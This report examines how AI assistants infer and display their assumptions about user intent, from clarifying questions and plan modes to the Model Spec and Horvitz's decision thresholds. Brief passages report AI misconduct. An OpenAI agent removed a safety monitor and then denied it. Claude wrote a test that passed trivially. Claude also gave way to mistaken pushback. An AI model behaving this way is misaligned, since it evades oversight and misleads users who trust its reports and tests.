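# Showing users what an AI assistant thinks they want, so that they can correct it

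## What is an assistant's model of user intent, and what does it mean to show it?

An AI assistant answers or carries out requests made in ordinary language. These requests are rarely complete, so the assistant fills the gaps with guesses. Its intent model is the set of goals, constraints, assumptions and preferences it currently attributes to the user, whether written down or only implicit in its behaviour. Software has inferred what people want for decades, but older systems matched a user's actions against a fixed list of plans or commands. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 research systems, points out that current assistants often have no such list.

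*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example. A teacher planning a field trip asks an agent (an assistant that acts on its own, here by browsing the web) what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher mentions the ages because youth tickets are probably cheaper. The teacher checks the agent's price against the aquarium's website, sees that it fits the budget and tells the agent to buy the tickets. At the door there is a surcharge because the agent had wrongly priced all the children as state residents.

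The request was underspecified, meaning that it left open a choice the user would have a preference about. Residency was an assumption, a single choice the agent made for the teacher because the request did not settle it. The price was task-valid because it satisfied the request as worded, but it was not user-valid because it did not fit what this teacher needed. Carefully checking the agent's steps did not help, because the agent had read the website correctly. Strictly speaking, the teacher's acceptance still counts as overreliance, which is accepting an AI system's output when the user's own knowledge or a check would have shown it to be wrong or one-sided. The teacher knew where the children lived, but nothing prompted them to think that it mattered.

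*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar with real users. Twelve employees of a large technology company used Magentic-UI, a research agent that operates a web browser. One task was to calculate what a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent assumed that the family lived outside Washington State. Two of the twelve noticed, one because the agent raised the matter and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. The aquarium's website has a box for residents to tick. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. The assumption therefore probably came from the layout of the website and had nothing to do with the user.

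Telling people to write fuller requests would only partly help because, as *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out, people leave out what seems obvious to them, even when their words allow several reasonable readings. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses *underspecified* more narrowly than this report does, for requests that pose a clear problem but omit a fact needed to solve it. It calls requests with more than one reading *ambiguous*. This report's definition covers both. Ambiguity is easier to detect because the competing readings can be found in the wording, whereas the wording doesn't show that a fact is missing, and the user seldom knows what the assistant lacks.

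What the user has already decided matters more to a designer. Someone who adds a sound to a virtual scene without giving a volume may be happy with any sensible level. A parent who wants a camera alert when a toddler is "getting into mischief" knows what that looks like but may be unable to describe it. Other people haven't yet decided what they want. In an example from *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), a manager asks a colleague to look into the Henderson account, receives a written risk analysis, and replies that they needed something else but can't say what. Two exchanges later, it turns out that the manager needed a short summary for a meeting.

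Ram and colleagues call these gaps underconstrained, underexpressed and indeterminate. Showing an assumption has a different effect in each. It wastes the time of the person who does not mind about the volume. The parent can compare it with an answer they already have in mind. The manager has no such answer yet, but may work out what they want by rejecting what they are shown. It is then hard to tell whether the first assumption was wrong or the manager changed their mind.

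### What an intent model contains

When a user asks for a restaurant recommendation, the goal is a good dinner, and a stated price limit would be a constraint. If the user gives no date, the assistant may fill in tonight as a default. Being vegan is a lasting preference that also applies to every later dinner. One Magentic-UI user who tried this task wished the agent had asked about budget and diet.

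Some of what people want is harder to learn by asking them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's AI assistant Claude should behave, distinguishes between a user's immediate desires, final goals and "background desiderata". If someone asks for one bug to be fixed, the fix is their immediate desire and working code is their final goal. They also expect the program to stay in the same programming language, which is a background desideratum they might not mention even if asked what they wanted. This is a reason for an assistant to show users what it thinks they want as well as ask them, since they can object to a choice they would never have thought to rule out.

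An intent model also includes the kind of help the user wants. A person who asks "am I in the wrong?" after a quarrel may want a judgement or comfort. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, prompted language models to state and score their assumptions about such users. For one post about a boyfriend who had deleted photographs, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave "validation seeking" 0.8 out of 1. Assuming that a user wants validation may often be a mistake. For questions written to hint at a wish for reassurance, participants chose emotional support or reassurance as the main thing sought 94% of the time when the question was put to another person, but 58% of the time when they imagined putting it to an AI system. The comparison is a little loose, because the human version asked what the asker was seeking and the AI version asked what the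 participant would expect. A separate task with more closely matched wording found a difference in the same direction.

Everything described so far could be written down as a plan, a list of requirements, or a paragraph about the user. An assistant that answers straight away has also settled on some interpretation, but that interpretation exists only in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Researchers can try to read it with a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as an assumed user need, from those activations. Cheng and colleagues trained such probes on Meta's Llama models, but did not claim that the written assumptions were beliefs or internal states of the model. An interface normally shows the written version, and separate tests are needed to find out whether it matches what drives the answer.

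Another limit is that a system can display an assumption only if something has identified it as one. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the behaviour of deep-research agents, which search the web and write reports, into asking, stating an assumption, and going ahead with no sign that the request was incomplete. In the last case, there is nothing to show unless a second process searches the agent's work for choices it made.

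### Six ways to show it

Designers have tried many arrangements. Most are mixed-initiative interfaces, in which both the user and the system can start actions, ask questions and take over. The aquarium trip can illustrate several of them.

- A clarifying question is one the assistant puts to the user to settle an open choice before going on: "Do all the children live in the state?"
- A restatement repeats the request as the assistant has interpreted it. With explicit confirmation, the system waits for a yes or no ("Resident tickets for 50 children and six adults, correct?"). With implicit confirmation, it mentions the interpretation in passing ("Looking up resident prices") and carries on unless the user objects.
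- An editable assumption is text or a control that the user can change, with the change fed back to the model. It could be a line reading "visitors: state residents" with a switch beside it. PISTA, a spreadsheet agent described by Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, begins with a list of requirements to which the user can add items or from which they can delete them.
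- An editable plan sets out the steps before the agent takes them. In Magentic-UI, someone buying museum tickets can change the plan so that the agent prefers the museum's own website to other sellers.
- A list of decisions after the work names the choices made along the way, for instance that a membership price assumes no guests. Sidecar, a prototype in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), puts similar "decision cards" on screen while the agent is still running. A card might name a formula that the agent chose and the prompt did not specify.
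- An open profile is a user profile that the person can see and edit, a user profile being a lasting record of what a system has inferred about someone, used across sessions. If it said "teaches in Washington State" and the teacher had moved to Oregon, one correction would carry over to later trips.

These do not all catch the same assumptions. A plan drawn up in advance would probably have read "find the ticket page, add up the prices" and left out residency, which came up only on the page itself. A list after the search would still have been in time for the teacher, who had not yet bought anything. It would also have had to mention that non-residents pay more, or the teacher might have read past it. (Agentic Path Maps, as the name suggests, display the paths an agent did not take.)

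If a system doesn't disclose how it interpreted a question, the user can also mistake its choice for an objective finding. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) gives the example "What is the average income in Paris?", which has several valid answers depending on how the system calculates it. Yet few systems let people do much with the interpretation itself. Ram and colleagues reviewed research prototypes for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design. In these prototypes, saved intent could mostly just be stored, looked up or refined, and almost none of them separated a passing idea from a firm decision. The review did not cover commercial assistants.

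### Evidence of having been understood

People deal with the same problem whenever they talk to each other, through a process psychologists call grounding. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as the process by which speaker and listener both come to believe that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener then has to accept it by giving some evidence of understanding.

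The absence of complaints is weak evidence of understanding, and people usually look for positive evidence, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting response (an answer, if the utterance was a question), or continued attention. When the exact content matters, they ask for more evidence. Callers to British directory enquiries, for example, repeated the telephone number back to the operator over 70% of the time.

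An assistant's answer can mislead because it is a fitting next turn. The teacher asked for a price and got one, so the assistant seemed to have understood, but the answer showed no sign of the residency assumption. A restatement works more like reading back a telephone number, because it lets the speaker compare the listener's version with their own. How much evidence of understanding is enough depends on the purpose. A rough figure for next year's budget needs less evidence than a purchase does, and the later calculation of when to ask takes this into account.

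Giving evidence of understanding also takes time and effort. Clark and Brennan list eleven burdens, including formulating an utterance, producing it, taking it in, waiting, and repairing a mistake, and the size of each depends on the medium. Saying "okay" takes almost no effort face to face but can be an interruption when two people are typing. Brennan uses the same reasoning in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* to explain why people writing letters or email check understanding in larger chunks than people talking. An assistant that works alone for twenty minutes is closer to a letter writer, which would favour a few grouped questions or one list over a string of small interruptions.

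According to Clark and Brennan, the two parties in a conversation try to keep their combined effort low. If so, a user should be willing to read a line of assumptions that avoids a long repair later. But Davies (2006) tested predictions from several such principles by coding the effort speakers put into recorded dialogue, and found stronger support for people saving their own effort than for their saving joint effort. If users behave this way, they might skip a list that takes ten seconds to read, even when it could have saved ten minutes. The dialogue theory was about people talking to people, though, so user studies are needed to show how far it applies to people using an assistant.

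Glassman, in *A Framework for Designing Human-Computer Communication Interfaces*, describes communication between a person and a computer as a loop. The person expresses an intent through words, examples, gestures or clicks. If the expression is at all ambiguous, the system has to infer what the person meant before it can act. It then gives feedback, which can include the result, a preview, the inferences it made and any model it has of the user. The person has to notice and understand the feedback, and may then revise the request or even the intent. Pressing a button with one fixed function skips the inference step.

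In these terms, the teacher's feedback included the result but not the inference. Glassman's loop also distinguishes between displaying something and the user taking it in, because a user can miss a note that is too far from where they are looking. Glassman proposes counting the trips round the loop until the user *confidently and correctly* understands that the system has got the intent right. The teacher was confident after one trip, but was wrong. Sometimes it is better for the user to finish the job without the system ever understanding the intent, and a study that makes people keep rephrasing would miss that outcome.

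### What a study can measure

A study can first measure whether users notice a wrong assumption. In the residency case, two of twelve participants did. The participants were already familiar with agents, so the proportion may well be lower among the general public.

The correction rate is the share of the assistant's wrong assumptions that the user notices and corrects, and it can be far lower than the share noticed. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three users noticed this, but none of them arrived at the correct answer. This example is an imperfect stand-in for a guess about a person, because the agent was guessing a price. The agent can be partly at fault when a correction fails. Two users who had noticed the residency assumption asked for resident prices, and Magentic-UI met neither request.

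The third thing to measure is friction, which is the time, attention and effort that questions or displays require from the user. For instance, people in the Agentic Path Maps experiment spent about 138 seconds longer on a display of several alternatives than on a single result. Researchers can time users directly and measure mental effort with questionnaires. They need to measure friction for everyone who saw the display, including users who had nothing to correct because the assistant had guessed right.

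## What do assistants show today, and what do their makers ask of them?

Coding agents, which write and change software on their own, offer some of the clearest examples of a visible intent model. Several have a "plan mode", in which the agent studies the existing code and proposes a course of action before changing anything. In the *Plan Mode* of Cursor, a code editor, the agent asks clarifying questions, reads the code and writes a plan. The user can edit the plan through chat or directly in the text file, then click a button to have the agent start building. The questions show which choices the agent has recognised as open, and the plan shows how it understands the goal and some of its assumptions.

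If the agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running the plan again. The company believes this is often faster than sending more messages to an agent that is partway through the work, but it gives no figures.

In March 2026, Google added a similar mode to Gemini CLI, an agent that runs in a text terminal. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes the mode as read-only, so the agent can search the user's code but can't modify it. The agent asks about the user's goals, then proposes a strategy for them to review. A wrong interpretation at this stage takes up some of the user's time in reading but doesn't damage anything.

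### Questions and permissions in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a plan mode too, and a separate tool for asking questions. When a task has several valid approaches, Claude can ask the user one to four multiple-choice questions, each with two to four options, and then stop work until the user answers. If someone wants help choosing the technology for a mobile app, Claude might ask which platforms the app is for. Anthropic says these questions are especially common in plan mode. Developers who build their own applications on the same software can also have Claude attach a small mock-up to each option, which helps with layouts and colour schemes. This would suit people who can't describe what they want but recognise it when they see it.

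Claude writes both the questions and the options, and developers can't add questions to this part of the exchange. They can add an "Other" box so that users can give an answer Claude hadn't thought of, but the box doesn't help if Claude never asked the relevant question.

Claude also asks for permission before certain actions, such as deleting files. This is explicit confirmation of an action, but someone can approve an action without learning the assumption behind it. If an agent had asked the teacher for permission to buy 56 aquarium tickets, the teacher would presumably have said yes.

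The two kinds of request also differ in how reliably a correction takes effect. If an application lets the user edit the action itself, for example by changing a file path, the software runs the edited version. If the user refuses the action and explains why, Claude reads the explanation and, in Anthropic's words, "may adjust its approach". Answers to clarifying questions also reach Claude as text, so they too take effect only if Claude acts on them. The two people who asked Magentic-UI for resident prices and didn't get them had made a correction that likewise depended on the model acting on it.

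Users can reduce interruptions by approving an action and all future actions that match it. But a later action of the same type could rest on a different assumption, and the user would no longer see a prompt.

### When the plan appears, and when it doesn't

Snowflake, which sells software for storing and analysing data, has a coding agent that sometimes suggests planning first. According to Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode*, the agent may do this if the requirements are ambiguous, if several approaches have significant trade-offs, or if the changes affect many files. It won't do so for simple fixes or when the user has given clear, specific instructions. The user can decline the suggestion. Cursor's editor suggests plan mode when a message contains keywords that indicate a complex task.

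Most of these criteria concern how complicated the work is, but a simple request can be underspecified too. The teacher's question about ticket prices was clear and specific, so an agent following rules like Snowflake's would probably have gone ahead. The criterion about ambiguous requirements would help only if the agent noticed the ambiguity, and nothing in the teacher's wording pointed to residency.

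Where a user starts an agent can also affect whether plan mode is available. In *[Feature] Linear integration*, a thread on Cursor's forum, users discussed having agents clarify a task before writing code. A reply explained that cloud agents, which run on remote computers, had plan mode if started inside the Cursor application but not if started from the website. Claude Code has a similar gap. Claude can hand parts of a job to other agents, called subagents, but they can't use the question tool. If a subagent comes across an open choice, it has to make an assumption or leave the choice to the agent above it.

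Some people avoid plan mode. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) describes giving Claude Code every permission from the start and watching it work. At first, plan mode didn't inherit all those permissions and kept asking for approval, which Ronacher found so annoying that he never really used it. This is one developer's experience with an early version, but it shows how one display can keep a user from seeing another. Because of the permission prompts, Ronacher missed the plans, which would have shown far more about how Claude had interpreted the task.

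### Decisions and defaults in the same tone of voice

Users who do read the plan may still miss the assumptions in it. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, Leth (2026), a software engineer who uses Claude Code, complains that a finished-looking plan doesn't mark which parts were decisions and which were defaults, and that an arbitrary choice reads as well as a considered one. When reviewing such plans, Leth tended to tidy up what was on the page and leave the overall shape as the model had set it in the first few seconds.

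In one example, Claude suggested that an app called Reckon keep each user's categories in its settings. Leth asked what would happen if someone had two devices. Settings don't sync between devices, so the categories wouldn't either, and Leth had to move them into the app's main data. That meant extra work, including a new way to handle deleted categories. The proposal stated the choice but not the assumption behind it, that syncing didn't matter. Leth noticed the assumption only because they had built apps that sync before, and a less experienced user could have approved the same proposal.

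Another mistake lasted longer. Reckon's screens don't let users reach the last step of one process without answering a required question. Leth and Claude still decided three times how the app should handle a user who got there without answering it. Claude wrote a test for this case, which always passed because the test itself created the impossible situation. Leth took the passing test as evidence that the decision was sound, and found the error only by going back to the point before they had first accepted that the case could occur.

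Leth is also wary of how easily Claude accepts corrections. When Leth objected to something Claude had got right, Claude usually gave way and explained why Leth's version was better. Leth now has a rule that Claude can't reverse its position on pushback alone and must say what changed its mind. A study of corrections that counted every accepted edit as an improvement would therefore include cases where the user made the result worse.

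These anecdotes come from one experienced developer, so they don't show how often plans mislead people. The complaint suggests a fairly easy change to the display, labeling each line of a plan as requested by the user, inferred by the agent or picked by default. Leth's own remedy is to ask for several options instead of one solution. This at least reveals that there was a choice, although every option could still rest on the same unstated premise.

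### Assistants that start without a request

In autumn 2026, several companies released personal assistants that act without being asked. Meta released Muse, OpenAI released Dots, and Anthropic responded with Claude Duet. Siegler, an investor and blogger who tested Muse and Dots, argues in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026) that this proactive behaviour is the main difference from earlier digital assistants. It gives people somewhere to start when they don't know what to ask for. Instinct, an assistant from a start-up of the same name, helped start the trend by messaging its users from the outset about what it could do for them.

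The assistants monitor a user's email, calendar and to-do list, and choose what to bring to the user's attention. One message might remind the user to reply to someone by a deadline. Another might gather old emails that help answer a question in a current thread. Sometimes the assistant offers to do something itself and asks for permission, though Siegler writes that many early adopters already let their agents do certain tasks automatically.

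Without a request, the assistant has to guess the goal as well as the details. The distinction between task-valid and user-valid results no longer helps much, because there is no wording for the result to satisfy, only the user's needs. The user sees the guess as a suggestion, usually before the assistant acts on it, but the suggestion may not reveal the assumptions behind it. For example, an assistant that suggests a reminder to answer an email by Friday is assuming that the user intends to answer it.

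Rejecting a suggested action should stop it, but the assistant learns little from the rejection. A user who rejects a reminder about an email might have dealt with the email already, or might want the same reminder tomorrow. The assistant would learn more if it showed its assumptions and let the user edit the one that was wrong.

Siegler thinks Muse and Dots strike a good balance, but warns that too many messages will annoy people and that suggestions can seem "creepy" if they reveal how much the assistant knows. The risk of seeming creepy gives companies an incentive to hide part of the intent model. Fully explaining why the assistant made a suggestion would help the user correct it, but would also remind them that the assistant had been reading their email.

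### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI publishes rules for its models' behaviour in the Model Spec, whose current version dates from 29 October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models now take more consequential actions and therefore need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

Every rule in the Spec has one of five levels. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that nothing in a conversation can override a rule at the top level, Root. A user can switch off a rule at the User level with an explicit instruction. The assistant sets aside a rule at the weakest level, Guideline, without any instruction if the context makes it clear that it should.

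In early 2025, the rule on stating assumptions was one of these weak defaults. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a Guideline, whereas the rule against sycophancy was at the User level. A weak default probably makes sense for reducing friction, since users shouldn't have to formally tell an assistant to stop asking about trivia. But someone who writes short, hurried messages might also stop seeing the assistant's assumptions without having chosen to.

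The Spec also linked clarifying questions to risk. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files on a user's desktop when asked to clean it up. The assistant was supposed to consider which actions depended on assumptions about what the user wanted, and to ask where appropriate. Sorting the icons into folders would also have been a guess, but the user could have undone it.

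In the 2026 text of its Model Spec, OpenAI warns against two opposite mistakes: following instructions only literally, and deciding privately what someone "really" wants. It regards the second as a threat to the person's agency. In the passage, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI tells GPT not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". This seems to apply directly to an assistant like Dots, whose suggestions are predictions of this kind.

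As Mowshowitz and 日本時事新聞 summarise the new text, GPT should respond to an open choice in one of several ways:

- If a question is ambiguous, GPT should cover every reading if it can. Someone who asked for the average income in Paris could get two figures, with a note on how each was calculated.
- If there are several reasonable ways to do a job, and the user would probably want to compare them, GPT should briefly mention the important trade-offs.
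- If the user might not stand by the request on reflection, GPT should check. An angry email is one example. GPT should also check if there is a new opportunity that the user might want to take.
- If the user has said they want to learn a skill and then asks GPT to do the work for them, it should explain the trade-off and let them choose between handing over the task and working on it together. OpenAI adds that GPT mustn't turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture.
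- If an action would burden the user well beyond what the request naturally implies, or would harm other people more than social norms allow, GPT needs explicit and specific permission.

The Spec's example of checking with the user involves someone who once asked GPT not to let them order sweets on impulse and now wants a lava cake. GPT would break the rules by ordering it straight away, which ignores the earlier request, or by flatly refusing, which gives that request too much weight. In the approved reply, GPT asks whether this is an intentional exception or whether the user would like to wait a while before deciding. This is a good clarifying question because it also reminds the user why GPT is asking. But the case is easy because the user has stated both of the conflicting wishes. The teacher had never mentioned residency, so there was no conflict for an assistant to notice. Mowshowitz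 similarly criticizes many of the new examples for having obvious answers and not teaching the model what to do in difficult cases.

The rule about permission is the firmest of the five, and it depends on how large the side effects are, regardless of how confident GPT is in its interpretation. It wouldn't have protected the teacher, who had asked for tickets, so buying the wrong ones wasn't a side effect. OpenAI moved the rule on side effects from the Root level to the User level so that users can explicitly waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this, but reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Claude Opus that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already permit.

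OpenAI also rules out certain assumptions. GPT may argue for one side of a question if someone explicitly asks it to. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that GPT shouldn't infer that preference merely from what it thinks the person wants to hear. A Root rule also requires GPT to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless it has explicit instructions otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test.

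The new section on context covers what GPT remembers from earlier conversations. GPT should carry over preferences and corrections so that people needn't repeat themselves, and it should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred. This second requirement, which 日本時事新聞 describes only briefly, is close to the marking that Leth wanted in plans. But in Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should also work remembered information into its answers silently or naturally where possible. GPT could follow both rules without the user knowing which parts of an answer rest on inference.

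### How the rules for Claude compare

According to Mowshowitz, the Spec is a set of rules for action, while Anthropic's constitution for Claude emphasizes character and virtue. The constitution distinguishes between a person's immediate desires, final goals and background desiderata as a way of thinking about what they want, and Claude has to apply that distinction to each case.

The two documents will often lead to the same behaviour. In the earlier bug-fix example, Claude should keep the same programming language without mentioning it, because that is a background desideratum. Under the Spec, GPT would probably need permission to rewrite the program in another language, because nobody would take a request for a bug fix to include that burden. In both cases the assistant can safely guess that the language should stay the same, and it needs to ask only before changing it.

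OpenAI and Anthropic may differ more when several answers are acceptable. OpenAI wants GPT to cover every reading of an ambiguous question if possible. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code instead describes Claude stopping to ask when a task has several valid approaches, so that it follows the user's preferences rather than guessing. The type of work probably explains most of this difference. A chat model can give two average incomes in two sentences, whereas a coding agent would have to build two versions of an app, and the user would have to look at both.

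These rules don't guarantee what an assistant will do. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The week before it published the new version, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. This was a single incident unrelated to interpreting a request, but a user who reads an agent's list of assumptions also relies on the agent to report its own work accurately.

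## When is it worth showing an assumption instead of asking or acting silently?

OpenAI's guideline from early 2025 had its models ask clarifying questions "when appropriate", but gave no method for deciding when that was. One method dates from 1999 and grew out of a dispute over whether software should act on people's behalf at all.

### Horvitz and the LookOut scheduler

In the 1990s, some interface researchers favoured direct manipulation, in which people point at and move visible objects on the screen and can quickly undo each step. Others favoured agents, programs that watch what someone is doing and step in to help. ACM (1997), a society for computing researchers, announced a debate at its CHI conference in which Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory would argue for agents and Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland for direct manipulation. Opponents of agents argued that most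 people want control and a sense of accomplishment, which they get by doing things themselves.

Two years later, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that the two approaches could work together. He thought that agents guessed badly at people's goals, ignored the consequences of acting on a bad guess, and gave people too few chances to steer or refine the result. The paper sets out twelve principles for addressing these problems and illustrates them with LookOut, an experimental scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook.

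When the user opened an email, LookOut used its text to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It did this with a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving.

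Several of the principles concern uncertainty about the user's goal. A system should estimate how likely a goal is and weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting on that estimate. It should ask about the uncertainties that matter most, while considering that a question may bother the user needlessly. It should also limit the harm from wrong guesses. People could dismiss LookOut by saying "nah" or "go away", or by ignoring it until it disappeared. If it didn't offer help when they wanted it, they could click an icon to start it. Even when it picked the wrong date, it still showed the user roughly the right part of the calendar.

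Horvitz also recommends doing less when there is more uncertainty. If LookOut couldn't find a specific day in an email, it opened the most relevant week and left the rest to the user. The aquarium agent could have done something similar by giving the teacher a price range that covered residents and non-residents.

The appointment that LookOut filled in was already an assumption the user could edit. LookOut also had a quieter setting in which it showed a red check mark on its icon instead of acting. Users could hover over the icon to see a summary of what LookOut would have done.

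### The expected-utility rule

Horvitz's rule for choosing between these options starts with *p*, the probability that the user has the goal in question, given the evidence. Each option has two utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, one for the case where the user has the goal and one for the case where they don't. The expected utility of an option is the average of the two, weighted by probability:

EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

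EU(wait) = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

EU(ask) = p × u(ask, goal) + (1 − p) × u(ask, no goal)

The system should choose the option with the highest expected utility. On a graph with p along the bottom, each option is a straight line, so the best choice changes only where two lines cross. If the system can only act or wait, setting the first two equations equal gives the threshold p*:

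p* = H / (H + B)

H is the harm of acting when the user didn't want the action, u(wait, no goal) − u(act, no goal). B is the benefit of acting when they did, u(act, goal) − u(wait, goal). The threshold p* rises with H and falls with B. If the assistant can also ask, two thresholds usually replace p*, one between waiting and asking and one between asking and acting.

As an example, suppose that acting is worth 1 if the user has the goal and 0 if not. Waiting is worth 0.2 and 0.8, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.6. One way to read the values for asking is that the user always answers correctly, the system then acts or waits as it should, and the question itself costs 0.2. The equations become:

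EU(act) = p

EU(wait) = 0.8 − 0.6p

EU(ask) = 0.6 + 0.2p

Asking and waiting are equally good when 0.6 + 0.2p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.25. Acting and asking are equally good when p = 0.6 + 0.2p, which gives p = 0.75. The system should therefore wait when p is below 0.25, ask when it is between 0.25 and 0.75, and act when it is above 0.75.

These thresholds depend on the circumstances. If an unwanted action were easy to undo, its utility might be 0.4 instead of 0, and the system should start acting at a probability of 0.5. If asking a question reduced utility by 0.4 instead of 0.2, asking would never be better than both acting and doing nothing. In Horvitz's example, an unwanted action is more disruptive to someone deep in another task, so the system should be surer before acting. For a user in a hurry, inaction is worse, so the threshold is lower. LookOut came with default utilities,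 but users could set their own or specify the two thresholds directly.

### Acting while showing the assumption

Horvitz's equations have no separate line for acting while displaying the assumption. The version below is this report's own illustration, with invented numbers. Let p now be the probability that an assumption is right, for example that all the children on the aquarium trip live in the state. Acting on it is worth 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, as before. Displaying it costs the user 0.05 in reading time, whether or not it is right. A wrong assumption that the user corrects is worth 0.7. If r is the correction rate, then:

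EU(show) = p + (1 − p) × r × 0.7 − 0.05

At p = 0.8, acting silently is worth 0.8 and asking is worth 0.76. Showing the assumption is worth 0.75 + 0.14r, which is better than acting silently only if users correct more than about 36% of wrong assumptions. The table gives the break-even value of r for other values of p.

| Probability the assumption is right | Best option without a display | Its expected utility | Correction rate needed for showing to be better |
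|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Ask | 0.70 | 71% |
| 0.7 | Ask | 0.74 | 43% |
| 0.75 | Ask or act | 0.75 | 29% |
| 0.8 | Act | 0.80 | 36% |
| 0.9 | Act | 0.90 | 71% |
| 0.95 | Act | 0.95 | Impossible |

Showing an assumption is most attractive when asking and acting silently are about equally good. When the assistant is less sure, asking is safer because it doesn't rely on the user noticing a wrong assumption. When the assistant's confidence is above about 0.93, it makes too few mistakes for showing the assumption to be worth the reading time, even if users catch them all.

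The 36% figure also applies only if users of a silent assistant never catch its mistakes. If they would catch some from the result alone, the display has to raise the correction rate by 36 percentage points. A later section reports the correction rates that researchers have measured.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often an agent's assumptions are right. Its agents turned written briefs into specifications for software that works out the shape of a part. In one set of runs, the agent's notes mentioned an assumption in five of the six wrong specifications, but also in 19 of the 41 right ones. Specifications with a noted assumption were therefore right 79% of the time, and those without one were right 96% of the time. With the numbers above, showing the notes would be worthwhile if users corrected about a third of the mistakes,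 but searching the other specifications for more assumptions would not be. The sample is small, and a specification can be wrong for a reason that the note doesn't mention. Letting the agent ask questions fixed all six errors, but the agent also asked 45 questions about briefs that were already complete.

The nearest published model to this fourth option is REVOIR, from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026). When a question is ambiguous, REVOIR has a language model propose five things the user might mean and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's replies to compare the value of asking first with the value of answering now and perhaps being corrected. REVOIR doesn't model showing the user an assumption, but it does count a correction as useful information.

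With a small Llama model and the largest word allowance, REVOIR asked 5.6 questions on average when its answer was final. When a simulated user could correct the answer, it asked 2.6 questions and received 1.3 corrections, and the answers scored about the same (0.55 and 0.56 out of 1). With the smallest allowance, letting the user make corrections slightly raised the total number of questions and corrections, from 1.9 to 2.2.

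The saving also depends on users correcting mistakes. REVOIR sets the chance of a correction to one minus the weight of the most likely meaning, which amounts to assuming that users correct every mistake. If the assistant is 80% sure, for example, that chance is 20%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared their simulated user with nine people, who read logged conversations and played the part of the person asking. The simulated user had rejected 18 of the 89 answers in the comparison. The people would have accepted ten of those 18, including six that conflicted with what the asker was supposed to have meant. They may have been more lenient than a real user because they were judging someone else's question, but the teacher with the aquarium tickets made the same kind of mistake.

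### What the calculation leaves out

A real task involves many assumptions. Suppose an assistant makes ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be right. None is worth showing by itself, yet there is a 40% chance that at least one is wrong. If one wrong assumption spoils the result, and the burden of showing all ten in a single list is still only 0.05, showing the list is worthwhile at a correction rate of just 18%. But a longer list takes longer to read, and people may be less likely to find the wrong line in it. A designer would do better to show the few assumptions that are both doubtful and damaging if wrong.

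The value of 0.7 for a corrected mistake applies only if the user can still fix the mistake. If the agent has already bought non-refundable tickets, an assumption shown alongside the purchase takes the user's attention and gives almost no benefit. The agent would have to show the assumption earlier and wait for an answer, which is explicit confirmation and interrupts the user about as much as a question. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's rule to any number of options. In its version, the system first discards any action the user hasn't permitted and any action whose chance of severe loss exceeds a fixed limit. It then compares the expected utilities of the remaining actions, so a large benefit can't make up for too high a chance of severe loss.

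Tang and colleagues also point out that an agent that stays silent can still step in later, when it knows more. For the teacher, the best time to step in was after the agent opened the ticket page and before anyone paid.

The correction rate can also change over time, because people get used to prompts. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that only 3 of 16 participants read consent prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" simply to make prompts go away. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code written by AI agents, and found that their approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points for Copilot's code and 3.8 for Devin's. Some of this rise could be justified trust, but the effort reviewers put into their comments pointed more towards habituation. A needless display takes time to read, and it may also make the next one easier to ignore.

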